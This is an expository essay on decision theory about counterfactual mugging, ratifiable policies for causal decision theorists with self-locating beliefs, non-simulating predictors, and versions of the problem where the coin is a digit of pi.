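Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a general way to test self-locating beliefs by constructing decision problems from Sleeping Beauty, working out what each belief would have someone do, and asking whether those actions look reasonable on reflection. The test applies to a belief and a decision theory together. It counts against combining halving with CDT, but it doesn't refute halving, because a halver who follows EDT passes it. Someone who wants to use the simulation to justify paying on causal grounds still needs thirding, or something close to it.

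### Ratifiable policies

CDT evaluates one decision at a time, but a decision's value can depend on the player's other decisions. The player therefore needs an expectation about how they will act, and they can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which is one they have no reason to abandon if they expect to follow it.

An agent can get stuck in a ratifiable policy that is much worse than the best one. In a version of the absentminded driver problem with different payoffs, the first exit is worth 1, the second exit 0, and missing both exits 2. The best plan is never to exit. But if the driver expects always to exit, he knows that any intersection he comes to is the first, since he never reaches the second. If he drives on just this once, he expects to leave at the next exit and get 0, so he exits now and gets 1. Always exiting is therefore ratifiable, although it is worth half as much as never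 exiting.

Never exiting is also ratifiable, which follows from a general result proved by Piccione and Rubinstein. In a problem where every decision belongs to the player or an exact copy, any policy that is best ex ante is ratifiable for a CDT agent with thirder beliefs. If such an agent preferred some other act to the ones the policy prescribes, making that act slightly more probable would raise the policy's ex ante value, so the policy couldn't have been the best.

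People sometimes shorten this to "UDT = CDT + SIA", where SIA stands for the self-indication assumption, another name for generalised thirding. The slogan overstates the result, because a CDT agent with thirder beliefs can follow any policy that UDT recommends but can also follow others, as the driver who always exits does. UDT chooses the whole policy at once, whereas the CDT agent cannot coordinate its decisions.

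Tewolde and colleagues compare this with EDT and a form of halving. Policies that are best ex ante always pass the EDT test, and policies that pass the EDT test always pass the CDT one, but neither converse holds. An EDT driver avoids getting stuck because he imagines driving on at both intersections and sees that this is worth 2. In any problem with only one information set, such as counterfactual mugging, only the best policies pass the EDT test. With several information sets, an EDT player can get stuck too. In one of their games, the player settles for a payoff of 1 when 1.25 is available, because getting 1.25 requires changing what they do in two information sets at once.

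A player may have practical reasons to settle for a ratifiable policy. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so probably no method solves every problem quickly. A policy is ratifiable when small changes no longer improve it, so a program can look for one by repeatedly making small improvements. This can also take very long in the worst case, but it is probably easier than finding the best policy.

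### The objection from two simulations

One critic of the simulation argument devised a game in which it seems to recommend a losing bet. Omega asks for $101 on tails, and on heads it pays $100 if it predicts that the player would have paid. On heads it runs two simulations of the player instead of one. The player is then twice as likely to be a simulation as to be real, so paying seems right, because 2 × $100 is more than $101. But a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $101 = −$0.50, and if the game were repeated, the player would lose more and more money.

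Generalised thirding gives the credence of 2/3. The mistake is in the next step, which credits each copy with a full $100. As the person defending the simulation argument replied, the two copies can't each have the power, on their own, to make Omega pay. The value of one copy's decision depends on how Omega uses both copies.

Suppose Omega picks one of the copies at random and goes by what it does. A copy's decision then counts only half of the time, and paying is worth

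2/3 × 50 − 1/3 × 101 ≈ −$0.33.

The CDT agent refuses, whatever it expects to do elsewhere. The figure is again the ex ante value divided by the expected number of decisions, 1.5.

Suppose instead that Omega gives the reward only if both copies pay. Now a copy's payment wins $100 if the other copy also pays and nothing otherwise. If the player expects to pay with probability *q*, paying is worth

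2/3 × 100*q* − 1/3 × 101 = (200*q* − 101)/3.

For someone who expects to refuse, this is about −$33.67, so refusing is ratifiable. For someone who expects to pay, it is +$33, so paying is also ratifiable, even though it loses $0.50 per game. The critic is partly right about this version. Each copy correctly thinks that its own refusal would cost the player $100, but there is only one $100 reward, and the player counts it twice. A third ratifiable policy, paying 50.5 per cent of the time, is the worst policy and loses about $12.75 per game.

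If one payment by either copy is enough, the CDT agent does better. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pay 49.5 per cent of the time, which is worth about $12.25.

| When Omega gives the reward | Best policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| A copy picked at random pays | Refuse | Refuse |
| Both copies pay | Refuse | Refuse; pay; pay 50.5% of the time |
| At least one copy pays | Pay 49.5% of the time | Pay 49.5% of the time |

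Under generalised thirding, the player therefore never has to accept the losing bet in these games, but may still accept it when both copies have to pay. A player could add a rule for choosing among ratifiable policies, such as taking the one with the highest ex ante value. With that rule the player always chooses well, but the choice then rests on the ex ante calculation instead of the self-locating beliefs that were supposed to guide it. An EDT agent with halver beliefs refuses the bet here without such a rule.

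### Predictors that do not simulate

Piccione and Rubinstein's result applies only if every decision that matters belongs to the player or an exact copy of the player. Cooper and colleagues ask whether it extends to other predictors.

In their framework, an agent chooses a policy, which gives each action a probability. Parts of the environment whose behaviour depends on that policy are called *dependants*. Each dependant has a dependence function, which turns the agent's action probabilities into the dependant's. The problem moves from state to state, and at each state the relevant dependant draws an action from its own probabilities, independently of earlier draws, until the problem ends with a payoff. If a dependence function leaves the probabilities unchanged, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent. Counterfactual mugging has two dependants, the real player on tails and Omega's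 prediction on heads, and a perfectly reliable prediction behaves like a copy.

Their simplest case of imperfect prediction is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time. Taking one box is worth $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000. If the predictor simulates the agent in half of the cases, this is Sleeping Beauty again, with two decisions when there is a simulation and one when there isn't. Thirding gives the agent a credence of 1/3 for being the simulation, while halving gives 1/4. For a thirder, taking one box is worth

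1/3 × 1,000,000 − 2/3 × 1,000 ≈ $332,667

more than taking both, which is the ex ante difference of $499,000 divided by 1.5.

The case of the twins Dorothea and Theodora is harder because Theodora's response to Dorothea's policy is nonlinear. Theodora also decides twice, with a drug in between that makes her forget the first decision, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates.

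Three simulated Dorotheas vote on each of Theodora's decisions, so there are six simulations and one real Dorothea. Under generalised thirding, Dorothea's credence is therefore 1/7 that she is the real one and 6/7 that she is a simulation. If she is real, she loses 2 by cooperating, but if she is a simulation, cooperating might tip the vote and win her 3.

Three policies are ratifiable. Dorothea can always defect, which is worth about 2.08. She can cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, which is worth about 2.19 and is her best policy. She can also cooperate about 36 per cent of the time, which is worth about 1.68 and is her worst policy. This last policy is ratifiable because small changes in how often she cooperates make no difference to the value at a minimum, just as at a maximum.

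Cooper and colleagues prove in general that whenever a finite number of simulated decisions can reproduce the dependence, every policy that is best ex ante is ratifiable in the model with simulations. To see why the ban on negative coefficients in the polynomial matters, suppose that Omega rewards indecision by giving the prize on heads with probability 4*q*(1 − *q*) to a player who pays with probability *q*. A player who always refuses gets nothing, so a simulating Omega would have to withhold the prize whenever all its copies refuse. But a player who pays half of the time is certain to get the prize, and however many copies of that player Omega runs, they might all refuse. No finite number of simulations can therefore imitate this Omega.

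### Is there a correct credence?

Cooper and colleagues point out that when a model with simulations fits, there are infinitely many acceptable sets of beliefs, because the agent can always add a simulation that the predictor ignores. In counterfactual mugging, suppose that after heads Omega runs *N* copies of the player and bases its prediction on one picked at random. The player's credence for being a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1), and paying is worth 9,900/(*N* + 1) dollars more than refusing. With one copy, the credence is 1/2 and paying is worth $4,950 more. With 99 copies, the credence is 99/100 and paying is worth $99 more, because each copy has only a 1/99 chance of being the one Omega uses. The player pays in both cases.

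If Omega runs simulations, a thirder's credence depends on how many there are, and a player who doesn't know the number has to estimate it. If Omega predicts in some other way, there is no number to estimate. The player may then choose any model that fits, and the choice changes the credence but not the set of ratifiable policies. In that case the credence looks more like a weight in a calculation designed to agree with the ex ante calculation than an opinion about where the player is.

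Cooper and colleagues extend the method to problems that simulations can only approximate. In another version of the twins' problem, Theodora's probability of cooperating contains a square root, so no finite number of simulations reproduces it. For any continuous dependence function, the predictor can instead sample the agent's choices many times, find how often each action came up, and apply the function to those frequencies. As the number of samples grows, the best policies in the approximate problems, which are always ratifiable, approach the best policies in the original. But bad policies can be ratifiable too. An approximation can stay close to the true function while having many small ripples, and each ripple can create new ratifiable policies. In one simple problem, every policy is the limit of ratifiable policies for some sequence of such approximations.

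A CDT agent, however, considers only what would happen if it departed from the policy it expects to follow, so it needs a model that is accurate only for policies very close to that one. Simulations can provide such a model exactly when the dependence function is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope at each point. The number of simulations the agent believes in may then vary with its policy, but the agent treats its policy as evidence about that number rather than a cause of it.

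Cooper and colleagues also define a method that doesn't need simulations, *generalised generalised thirding*, which multiplies the expected number of times each dependant acts by a weight for how strongly it responds to small changes in the agent's policy. For differentiable functions, every policy that is best ex ante is again ratifiable. In the version with the square root, Dorothea's best policy is always to cooperate. If she expects to do that, one acceptable choice of simulations gives her a credence of 1/3 for being herself, while one acceptable choice of weights gives her 1/6. CDT recommends cooperating in both cases.

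### Where the method fails

Some predictors defeat any approach of this kind. One is the Omega who reads the player's code and rewards anyone who pays at least half of the time, so that paying exactly half of the time is best. For that policy to be ratifiable, paying and refusing must look equally good to the player, so the possible loss of $100 must balance the possible gain of the prize, weighted by the player's credences. But credences that balance the two when the prize is $10,000 won't balance them when it is $20,000, even though paying half of the time is the best policy for both prizes. The player would have to change their view of who they are because the prize has gone up, and Cooper and colleagues don't allow self-locating beliefs to depend on payoffs.

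They prove a broader result about discontinuous dependence functions. For at least one problem, the best policy is not ratifiable under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, the agent must give some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and must see its own act as making that copy's act more likely. Second, it must give no credence to positions that its policy never reaches.

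The method also depends on copies that randomise independently. Suppose that the copies always act alike in the game where Omega runs two copies and a payment by either one wins the $100. Paying half of the time then has no advantage, and refusing is the best policy. But a CDT agent that expects to refuse will think that it is probably a copy, that the other copy will refuse, and that paying would therefore win the reward. Paying is worth $33 on these beliefs, so refusing isn't ratifiable. In a similar example from Cooper and colleagues, an agent may pay $1 for either of two boxes, and a predictor has put $3 in the box that its simulation of the agent didn't take. Independent copies can gain an average of $0.50 by choosing a box at random. Copies that always act alike should take neither box, but an agent that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so it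 wants to buy one.

A deterministic player either pays or refuses with certainty, so their copies always act alike. This causes no problem in Nesov's game, because there is only one prediction and paying is better than refusing no matter what the player expects to do.

### A player who has seen tails

Under generalised thirding, as Piccione and Rubinstein used it, a player gives credence only to positions they can't tell apart from their present one. A player who refuses to pay and is certain that the coin landed tails therefore gives no credence to being a simulated copy in the case where the coin landed heads, and the theorem gives them no reason to pay.

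In an appendix, Cooper and colleagues explain why they don't restrict credence in this way. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins who reason alike but wear shoes of different colours, each twin can see her own shoes, so she knows which twin she is. If she gives no credence to being the other, then according to CDT she should defect, although a policy of cooperating would be better for her. The colour of her shoes has nothing to do with how closely the twins' choices match. Cooper and colleagues also prefer not to assume that a predictor works by simulating the agent with exactly the observations the agent now has.

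They extend their method to agents with several possible observations by treating each observation separately. The agent holds its policy for the other observations fixed and considers how strongly each dependant responds to what the agent would do on seeing this one. If the dependence is smooth enough, the best policy is still ratifiable. In Nesov's problem, the relevant observation is the request for $100 after tails. Omega's prediction on heads responds to the player's policy for that observation exactly as the real player's act does. With equal weights, the player's credence that they are the prediction is one half, and paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing.

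So a player can see the coin land tails, be certain of it, and still have the credences that make CDT recommend paying. But these credences no longer describe what the player might be. The twin sees red shoes but gives credence to being the sister in blue ones, and Nesov's player sees tails but gives credence to being a prediction that Omega makes only after heads. A player who refuses to pay can object that such beliefs are false.

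Some causal decision theorists would also reject the standard that the beliefs are meant to meet. Cooper and colleagues judge a policy ex ante by the results to expect given that the agent has it, whether or not adopting the policy would cause those results. If a predictor in Newcomb's problem relied on the agent's genes, a CDT agent deciding today whether to commit to one box would see no point in committing, because that can't change the genes. Cooper and colleagues still count taking one box as the best policy, and the self-locating beliefs they propose can then lead a CDT agent to take one box, even though it would have declined on causal grounds to commit to doing so.

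## What changes when the coin is a digit of pi that the player can work out?

In September 2009, six months after he posed counterfactual mugging, Nesov published a version without a coin in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*. Omega announces that it has just learned that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks the player for $100. If the digit had turned out to be odd, Omega would have given the player $10,000, but only if the player would agree to pay when the digit is even. Nesov called this logical counterfactual mugging. A mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss is a *logical coin*.

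Someone who has never looked up the digit knows no more about its parity than about how a covered coin landed. If they consider odd and even equally likely (where those probabilities come from is a separate problem), a policy of paying is again worth $4,950 and one of refusing is worth nothing. Nesov considered the case essentially the same as the original. He thought that an AI acting on human preferences should pay and that a human probably should too, though he had changed his mind about humans more than once.

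Omega can show a simulated player a simulated coin that has landed tails, and the player cannot tell that the coin is simulated. But a simulated player can calculate a digit of pi and may find that Omega's announcement is false, because arithmetic gives the same results inside a simulation as outside.

### A pi with a different digit

A coin that landed tails might have landed heads if it had been spinning slightly faster, and we could describe that world in as much detail as we liked without contradicting ourselves. A digit of pi has no consistent alternative, because the definition of pi fixes every digit. If the 10,000th digit is even, the claim that it is odd contradicts the definition, and anyone who calculates the digit can find the contradiction.

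This matters because, as Schwarz pointed out in his criticism of FDT, everything follows from a falsehood (the principle of explosion). *Logical Uncertainty*, a page on the Alignment Forum, shows how this rule can distort the value of an ordinary bet. A bettor thinks the googolth digit of pi is equally likely to be even or odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). One of these possibilities is false, so it implies that the bettor will win $1 billion. The bet then seems to be worth at least half a billion dollars, whatever its terms.

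Nesov wanted his version to discredit the intuition that a coin could land either way but a mathematical truth couldn't. One reader took him to mean that someone can speak meaningfully of both the case where the millionth digit of pi is odd and the case where it is even, as long as they don't know the digit. That seems right for a player who never calculates it, but it is less clear what such talk means once the player knows the digit.

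Another reader asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the parity of the 10,000th positive integer, or of 0, which would require saying what happens if 0 is odd. Nesov replied that the difference is one of degree. A distant digit of pi has little to do with the rest of what a person knows, so we can imagine changing it and leaving everything else alone. The parity of 1 affects so much that changing it would be hard and not at all intuitive, but he trusted that the idea extends that far.

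A further comment illustrates the problem with the question of what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8. Someone who multiplies in the usual way adds 30 and 8 and gets 38. Someone who multiplies in binary never uses the fact that 3 × 3 is 9, so they still get 39. The supposition has no definite consequence until we say whose calculation it changes, and at which step.

### Told that it is even, or if it were even

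Suppose the digit is odd and Omega is deciding whether to award the prize. It needs to know what the player would do in the even case, which could mean what they would do if *told* that the digit is even, or if the digit *were* even. With a coin, we can usually ignore the difference, because a player who hears that the coin landed tails behaves the same way whether or not it did.

The question of what the player would do if told that the digit is even has a definite answer, even though the statement is false. People respond to false statements all the time, and if the player is a program, Omega can run it on that input and see what it outputs. The reader who asked about 0 made this point, but argued that the question of what the player would do if the digit were even has no objective answer, because whatever Omega computes would depend on the details of its own program. A player who knew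 those details and wanted the prize would rewrite their own code until Omega's method gave the answer they wanted. The reader concluded that no decision procedure can be stable if it has to cope with such problems, since each such Omega would give the player a reason to change their procedure.

Nesov's wording fits the harder question better. His Omega computes what the player would do if the digit were even. He says a direct prediction won't work for this, because when the digit is odd, the player never observes that it is even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also has Omega evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

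Other writers give reasons to prefer the easier one. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* argues that such suppositions are more about a person's knowledge of the world than about the world. In its example, a predictor knows how two people respond to information. Each will choose option A on hearing either that the other will choose A or that the other will make the same choice as them. In the discussion of *What's the deal with logical uncertainty*, one participant says that there are no worlds with a different pi, or at least that nobody knows how to make sense of one, but that it is easy to imagine having the same experiences in a different situation. For example, the player might have misheard a question about some other digit.

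If Omega asks what the player would do when told that the digit is even, we can draw the simulation node without imagining an impossible world. When the digit is odd, Omega runs a copy of the player and falsely tells it that the digit is even. Pi has its ordinary value in the copy's world. As long as neither of them calculates the digit, neither can tell whether it is the copy or the real player, and the late-simulation tree works as it did for the coin.

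### Checking Omega's claim

Now give the player a reliable way to calculate the digit before answering. If the digit is even, Omega is speaking to the real player, whose check agrees with the announcement. If the digit is odd, Omega is speaking to the copy. It says "even", the copy checks, and the result is odd. (Whether the player should trust the calculation this far is a question of its own.)

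The player can now distinguish the copy's decision node from the real player's, so the two nodes no longer belong to one information set. A policy must specify an action for each result of the check.

| Policy | Digit is odd | Digit is even | Value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the check contradicts Omega | +$10,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Pay only if the check agrees with Omega | $0 | −$100 | −$50 |
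| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

These are the same values as in the coin version for a player who could tell the simulation from reality. Before anyone knows the digit, the ability to check is worth $50 to the player, because it saves them $100 half of the time.

The player's ability to check the digit weakens the usual dispute over whether to pay. UDT and CDT both now tell a real player whose check agrees with Omega to refuse. The copy finds that Omega's announcement was false and can infer that it is a copy, so if it cares about the real player's money, it has an ordinary causal reason to pay. With an ordinary coin, the theories disagree because the player can't check which node they have reached.

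Whether the player has fooled Omega depends on what Omega set out to learn. If it wanted to know what the player does when told that the digit is even, it got the right answer, because it told the copy "even" when the digit was odd, and the copy paid. But Omega has learned nothing about what the player does when the digit really is even, which is what Nesov's offer depends on. An Omega that wants to reward people who would pay $100 on even has to prevent the check from exposing the simulation.

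The predictor could change the copy's calculation as well as the announcement, so that the copy finds that the digit is even. The real player also finds that it is even, so the player can't tell from the result whether they are the copy.

| Policy | The copy's check is left alone | Omega makes the copy's check come out even |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the check contradicts Omega | $5,000 | $0 |
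| Pay only if the check agrees with Omega | −$50 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Always paying is now best. Paying only when the check agrees does equally well, because the check never disagrees. The two nodes again form one information set, and the player is in the same position as someone who has heard that a coin landed tails.

A player may not know whether Omega would alter the copy's calculation. Let *t* be the probability that it does so if the digit is odd. With Nesov's stakes, always paying is worth $4,950 whatever *t* is, while paying only on a contradiction is worth 5,000(1 − *t*) dollars. Always paying is therefore better if *t* is above 1 per cent, so refusing because of a check makes sense only if the player is more than 99 per cent sure that Omega leaves the calculation alone.

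Omega can also keep the simulation hidden without interfering with anyone's arithmetic, if it chooses the digit's position at random. Nesov mentions this reading of his problem. Suppose Omega draws either 10,000 or 10,001, where the digits are 8 and 5. If it draws 10,001, it runs the copy and tells it that it drew 10,000. The copy checks the 10,000th digit and finds that it is even, as the real player would. Neither can tell from the check whether they are the copy, because Omega lied to the copy only about the draw. Paying is worth $4,950 again, but the random draw now serves as the coin, and what the player doesn't know is which number Omega drew.

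### Changing the calculation from outside

Nesov describes the alteration as surgery on a program. His player has a procedure that calculates the *n*th digit of pi, another that tests whether the digit is odd, and a rule that uses the test result to decide whether to pay. In his example, the rule is to pay only if the digit is odd. When *n* is 10,001, the digit is 5, so the unaltered program pays. Omega puts "false" in place of the expression that tests whether the digit is odd. The altered program doesn't pay, so Omega withholds the prize.

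A reader asked what Omega would do with a program that pays if it can prove a contradiction. The answer was that the surgery doesn't produce contradictions. Omega deletes the calculation of the 10,000th digit and writes 7 in its place, rather than making the calculation give 7. This leaves a different program that runs normally. The supposition "if the digit were different" becomes a question about an ordinary program, so the principle of explosion doesn't apply.

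When the coin is a digit of pi, Omega has to find the right part of the player's program to replace. The player learns the result of a coin toss through one observation, but a program may work out the digit in several places, by different methods, in code that is hard to read. Nesov recognised this difficulty and answered that the meaning of the problem identifies the code, because a player who considers what to do if the digit is even is talking about whatever part of them settles whether it is even. This defines what Omega has to find but doesn't provide a way to find it.

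In April 2025 the same difficulty came up in the comments on *VDT a solution to decision theory*, a humorous post that recommends taking whichever action a language model rates as having the best vibes. One commenter thought people should obviously pay if Omega edits their knowledge of the digit along with everything that follows from it, or if it looks at what they do when "told the wrong answer and didn't check it". Another asked for an algorithm to turn an arbitrary mind into a graph of causes and make the edit, and suggested trying it on something simple, such as the early language model GPT-2. If there is no unique way to do this, the right decision depends on how Omega does it. The player might be able to exploit Omega's method to get a favourable prediction, or might have to rebuild themselves into something the method can handle.

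The first commenter agreed that it depends on what Omega is doing and gave no formal account, but did say where the player should stop updating. Suppose Omega says that it hasn't yet looked up the 33rd digit of pi, explains the offer, looks, and announces that the digit is 5. The player should use everything they knew up to the announcement, because that is where the real case and the edited case diverge. If Omega instead edited all of a player's memories so that pi had always begun 3.15, the cases would diverge much earlier. This rule works well if the player answers as soon as they hear the digit, but if they stop to calculate after the announcement, we still have to know whether Omega's edit covers the calculation.

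A commenter on Nesov's post argued that if Omega predicts by altering a program and running it, the program can't tell whether it is the original or the altered one. When its routine returns "odd", the digit may be odd, or Omega may have changed the routine to always return "odd". The commenter thought that a player in this position should act as if they didn't know the parity, and should therefore pay. The player can still believe that the parity is mathematically fixed, since they are only unsure which it is.

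This is the indistinguishability argument for the simulation node, applied to arithmetic. This version is more demanding for the player than the coin version, where they had to doubt Omega's report and perhaps their own eyes. Here they have to doubt a calculation they have just finished, in some cases one they could repeat in their head.

Nesov replied that he no longer separated uncertainty about mathematics from uncertainty about what one's own program will output. An agent can have a program's source code without knowing how the program behaves, and it may treat several behaviours as possible until it has worked through the steps. This account works well for an agent that hasn't done the calculation, but it doesn't cover an agent that has done it and must decide whether to keep treating the other result as possible.

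### A tree with a move for calculating

In a 2014 comment on Slepnev's post proposing to model UDT with game trees, lackofcheese claimed that the logical version could also be drawn as a tree. The tree gives the player a move called CALCULATE in addition to paying. The best strategy is not to calculate and to pay whenever Omega asks, even if the player has for some reason calculated first.

Slepnev agreed that the diagram gives the right answer, but didn't think it was formal enough. It starts from a logical prior, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that nobody has worked out yet, without defining what such a prior is. One of the two worlds in the tree is also logically inconsistent. He asked how we know that calculating the digit by a different method in that world would give the same result, rather than "blow up the calculator or something".

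The objection concerns the nodes that follow CALCULATE. We can't group them into information sets without knowing what the player sees at each. If the calculation comes out even in both branches, the nodes belong in the same set and the player should pay. If it comes out odd in the branch where the digit is odd, they belong in separate sets, and the best policy is to pay only when there is a contradiction. An inconsistent description gives no reason to prefer either assumption, so whoever draws the tree has to choose.

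In reply, lackofcheese said that only one of the two worlds ever happens. The player calculates in the actual world in both branches, and in one of them Omega has operated on the player, so calculating shouldn't help. This answers Slepnev if Omega really builds an altered copy, because an altered program has a definite output, which we can find by running it. It doesn't answer him if Omega has altered nobody and is reasoning about a world in which the digit is different. lackofcheese acknowledged that the reply also assumes Omega's surgery makes sense, and added that Omega usually gets the benefit of the doubt.

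The same commenter then wondered whether a player could detect the surgery. Calculating the digit wouldn't be enough, since Omega would have arranged that result. But the player could run a proof-searching program in isolation and have it connect the digit with as many other mathematical facts as possible. If the program derives a contradiction, someone has tampered with the digit, so the player is in Omega's simulation and should pay. Otherwise the player should refuse. If this test always worked, the player would earn the $5,000 that comes from paying only on a contradiction.

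A player who computes the digit in two ways would defeat a careless Omega. Suppose the 10,001st digit is 5 and Omega makes the player's digit routine output 8. The player sums the first 10,001 digits without using that routine, subtracts the sum of the first 10,000, and gets 5. The two answers disagree, so the player pays. To prevent this, Omega has to change the sums too, and then everything else the player might compare with them.

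Omega can shorten the work by altering the detector's verdict. The detector is also a program, and if Omega can write "even" in place of a calculation, it can write "no contradiction" in place of a search, so no detector is safe against every Omega. But each further edit makes the altered copy less like the player. If Omega has to overwrite most of a careful player's reasoning to stop them noticing, it is doubtful that the copy still shows what that player would do. The detector therefore shows that making the calculation come out even takes much more editing for some players than for others.

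Slepnev still felt that uncertainty about mathematics has to be "tackled head on, rather than kept unspecified behind diagrams". His critic largely agreed. Once someone has drawn a tree, its best strategy is uncontroversial, but we need a theory of why to draw it one way rather than another.

### Is the problem defined at all?

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, another of Slepnev's posts, considers an agent that must choose its decision procedure before it can calculate the millionth digit of pi, but that will be able to calculate the digit by the time Omega asks for money. A commenter called jacobt objected that this problem isn't well defined. If the digit is even, the agent verifies that and Omega asks for money. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent only if the agent would have paid after verifying that the digit was even. But an agent that checked an odd digit would find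 that it is odd, so according to jacobt there is nothing for Omega to predict.

As jacobt noted, the objection doesn't apply to an agent that never verifies the digit, because Omega can lie to it. One could also ask what the agent would do if its verification malfunctioned and reported "even". That question has an answer, but jacobt thought it introduces doubts about one's own mental faculties, which the problem was not supposed to be about.

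In one reply, the agent has two separate functions. One calculates the digit and returns its parity, and the other takes the parity and decides whether to pay. Omega can examine the second function by itself, give it the input "even", and see whether it pays. This makes the problem well defined for any agent built this way. It also suits Slepnev's setting, because an agent that writes its decision procedure in advance can write it so that Omega can read it. The reply doesn't help with agents whose calculation and decision are not separate, which presumably include human players.

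A more ambitious reply is that Omega should compare the lengths of proofs. When the digit is odd, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, because the "if" clause is false. Omega should believe whichever statement has the shorter proof.

Suppose an agent calculates the digit and pays if it is even. A proof that it would pay can start by assuming that the digit is even. The agent's routine calculates digits correctly, so it would get "even" and pay. This proof doesn't require calculating the millionth digit, but a proof that the agent would refuse has to establish that the digit is odd, which takes a very long calculation. Because the shorter proof is the one that the agent pays, Omega awards the prize, even though a real run of the agent would have found an odd digit.

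The rule also removes the advantage that an agent could gain by checking the digit. Suppose an agent pays only if its check contradicts Omega. If we assume that the digit is even and that Omega says so, the check agrees with Omega and the agent refuses. This proof is also short, so the agent gets no prize, and its policy is worth nothing instead of $5,000. Omega makes the same predictions as if it had made the check come out even, but without altering anyone. However, it also runs no copy of the player, so the argument from indistinguishability gives the player no reason to pay.

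One participant objected that the rule penalises an agent for something beyond its control. If there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, shorter than any proof about what the agent does, then both implications also have short proofs, because both start from the false claim that the digit is even. Omega's verdict may then have nothing to do with the agent's disposition, and the agent could lose the prize just because the digit is easy to calculate.

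The answer was that a logical coin may need to be harder to work out than simple facts about the agent. If it were as easy as 1 = 1, an agent considering the offer in advance would already know the result, and even a CDT agent able to commit itself would see no reason to. It is then unclear why a UDT agent should pay. The restriction is sensible and explains why most people feel differently about the millionth digit of pi and the parity of 0. It also makes the verdict depend on who is playing, since a digit that takes one agent an hour to work out may take another a millisecond. The length of a proof also depends on which theorems one may assume, so two Omegas that assume different theorems could make different predictions about the same player.

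The replies interpret the words "if the digit were even and the player verified it" in different ways, so jacobt was right that they don't settle what Omega predicts. In the same discussion, one participant granted that Omega has to reason about an impossible case when it awards the prize, just as the player does when deciding whether to pay, which made formulating the problem look about as hard as solving it.

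## Does checking a calculation count as an observation?

A UDT agent does not let observations, such as seeing how a coin lands, change its policy. If calculating a digit of pi gives a different kind of knowledge from observation, a player could pay Omega when it uses a coin and, without contradicting themselves, refuse when it uses a digit they have calculated. In January 2011 Nesov published a thought experiment about this difference, called Counterfactual Calculation.

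### Two test sheets

You are taking a test that asks whether *Q*, a formula for a whole number, is even. The formula is too complicated for you to work out, and you consider even and odd equally likely. You have an old calculator that displays the right parity 99 per cent of the time. Its errors are random, so no particular formula is certain to produce a wrong answer. You type in *Q*, the display shows "even", and you write "even" on your test sheet.

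Omega then asks you to consider the case where you typed in the same formula on the same occasion, but the display showed "odd". In that case, Omega will write the answer you choose on your counterpart's sheet, regardless of what your counterpart would have written. What should Omega write?

The argument for "even" is that *Q* is the same formula in both cases, and its parity doesn't depend on what a calculator shows. You are 99 per cent sure that *Q* is even, so the calculator in the other case is probably wrong. One reader found the problem so easy that they asked what they were missing.

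But your counterpart has the same calculator, and their reason for writing "odd" is as good as your reason for writing "even". If you had planned for both possible displays before using the calculator, you would have wanted each sheet to match its own display. On this argument, Omega should write "odd".

Nesov used the case to contrast *observational knowledge*, which you get by looking at something like a display, with *logical knowledge*, which you get by thinking. He asked why observational knowledge works in your own case but not in the other one. He said that on an updateless analysis you don't know the answer, except in the sense that you should bet a certain way. He thought this left something unexplained, because you do seem to know the answer after looking at the display.

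### Three ways to weigh the other case

Before you type in the formula, there are four possibilities, with these probabilities:

| | Display shows "even" | Display shows "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* is even | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| *Q* is odd | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Only one row can describe the real *Q*, and you don't know which. Holding *Q* fixed means that your case and your counterpart's are in the same row.

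An updateless player looks at the right-hand column, because Omega's question is about the sheet that goes with an "odd" display. On that sheet, "odd" is correct with a weight of 0.495 and "even" with a weight of 0.005. Suppose Omega always fills in that sheet as the player would direct on seeing "even". A player who directs it to write "odd" is right 99 per cent of the time. A player who directs it to write "even" is right only half the time, because the sheet then has "even" on it whatever the calculator shows.

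A player who updates starts from a probability of 0.99 that *Q* is even. If they take the other case as given and ask only which answer would be correct there, the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of "even".

A player can also update and then weight the other case by its probability. An "odd" display has a probability of 0.01 if *Q* is even, since it would be an error, and 0.99 if *Q* is odd. The weight is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for "even" and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for "odd", so this player is indifferent.

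| How the player weighs the other case | Weight for "even" | Weight for "odd" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the prior | 0.005 | 0.495 | "Odd" |
| Updates and ignores how probable the case is | 0.99 | 0.01 | "Even" |
| Updates and weights the case by its probability | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | Either |

One commenter reached the last of these answers, describing the choice as a 99 per cent chance of doing better in 1 per cent of worlds against a 1 per cent chance of doing worse in 99 per cent of them. The commenter broke the tie by choosing "odd" because they were risk-averse and would rather be wrong in a few worlds than run a small risk of being wrong in nearly all of them.

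All three players use the same prior and the same calculator, hold *Q* fixed, and make no arithmetic mistakes. They disagree about whether seeing "even" justifies a belief about *Q* that you can use when deciding for someone who saw "odd".

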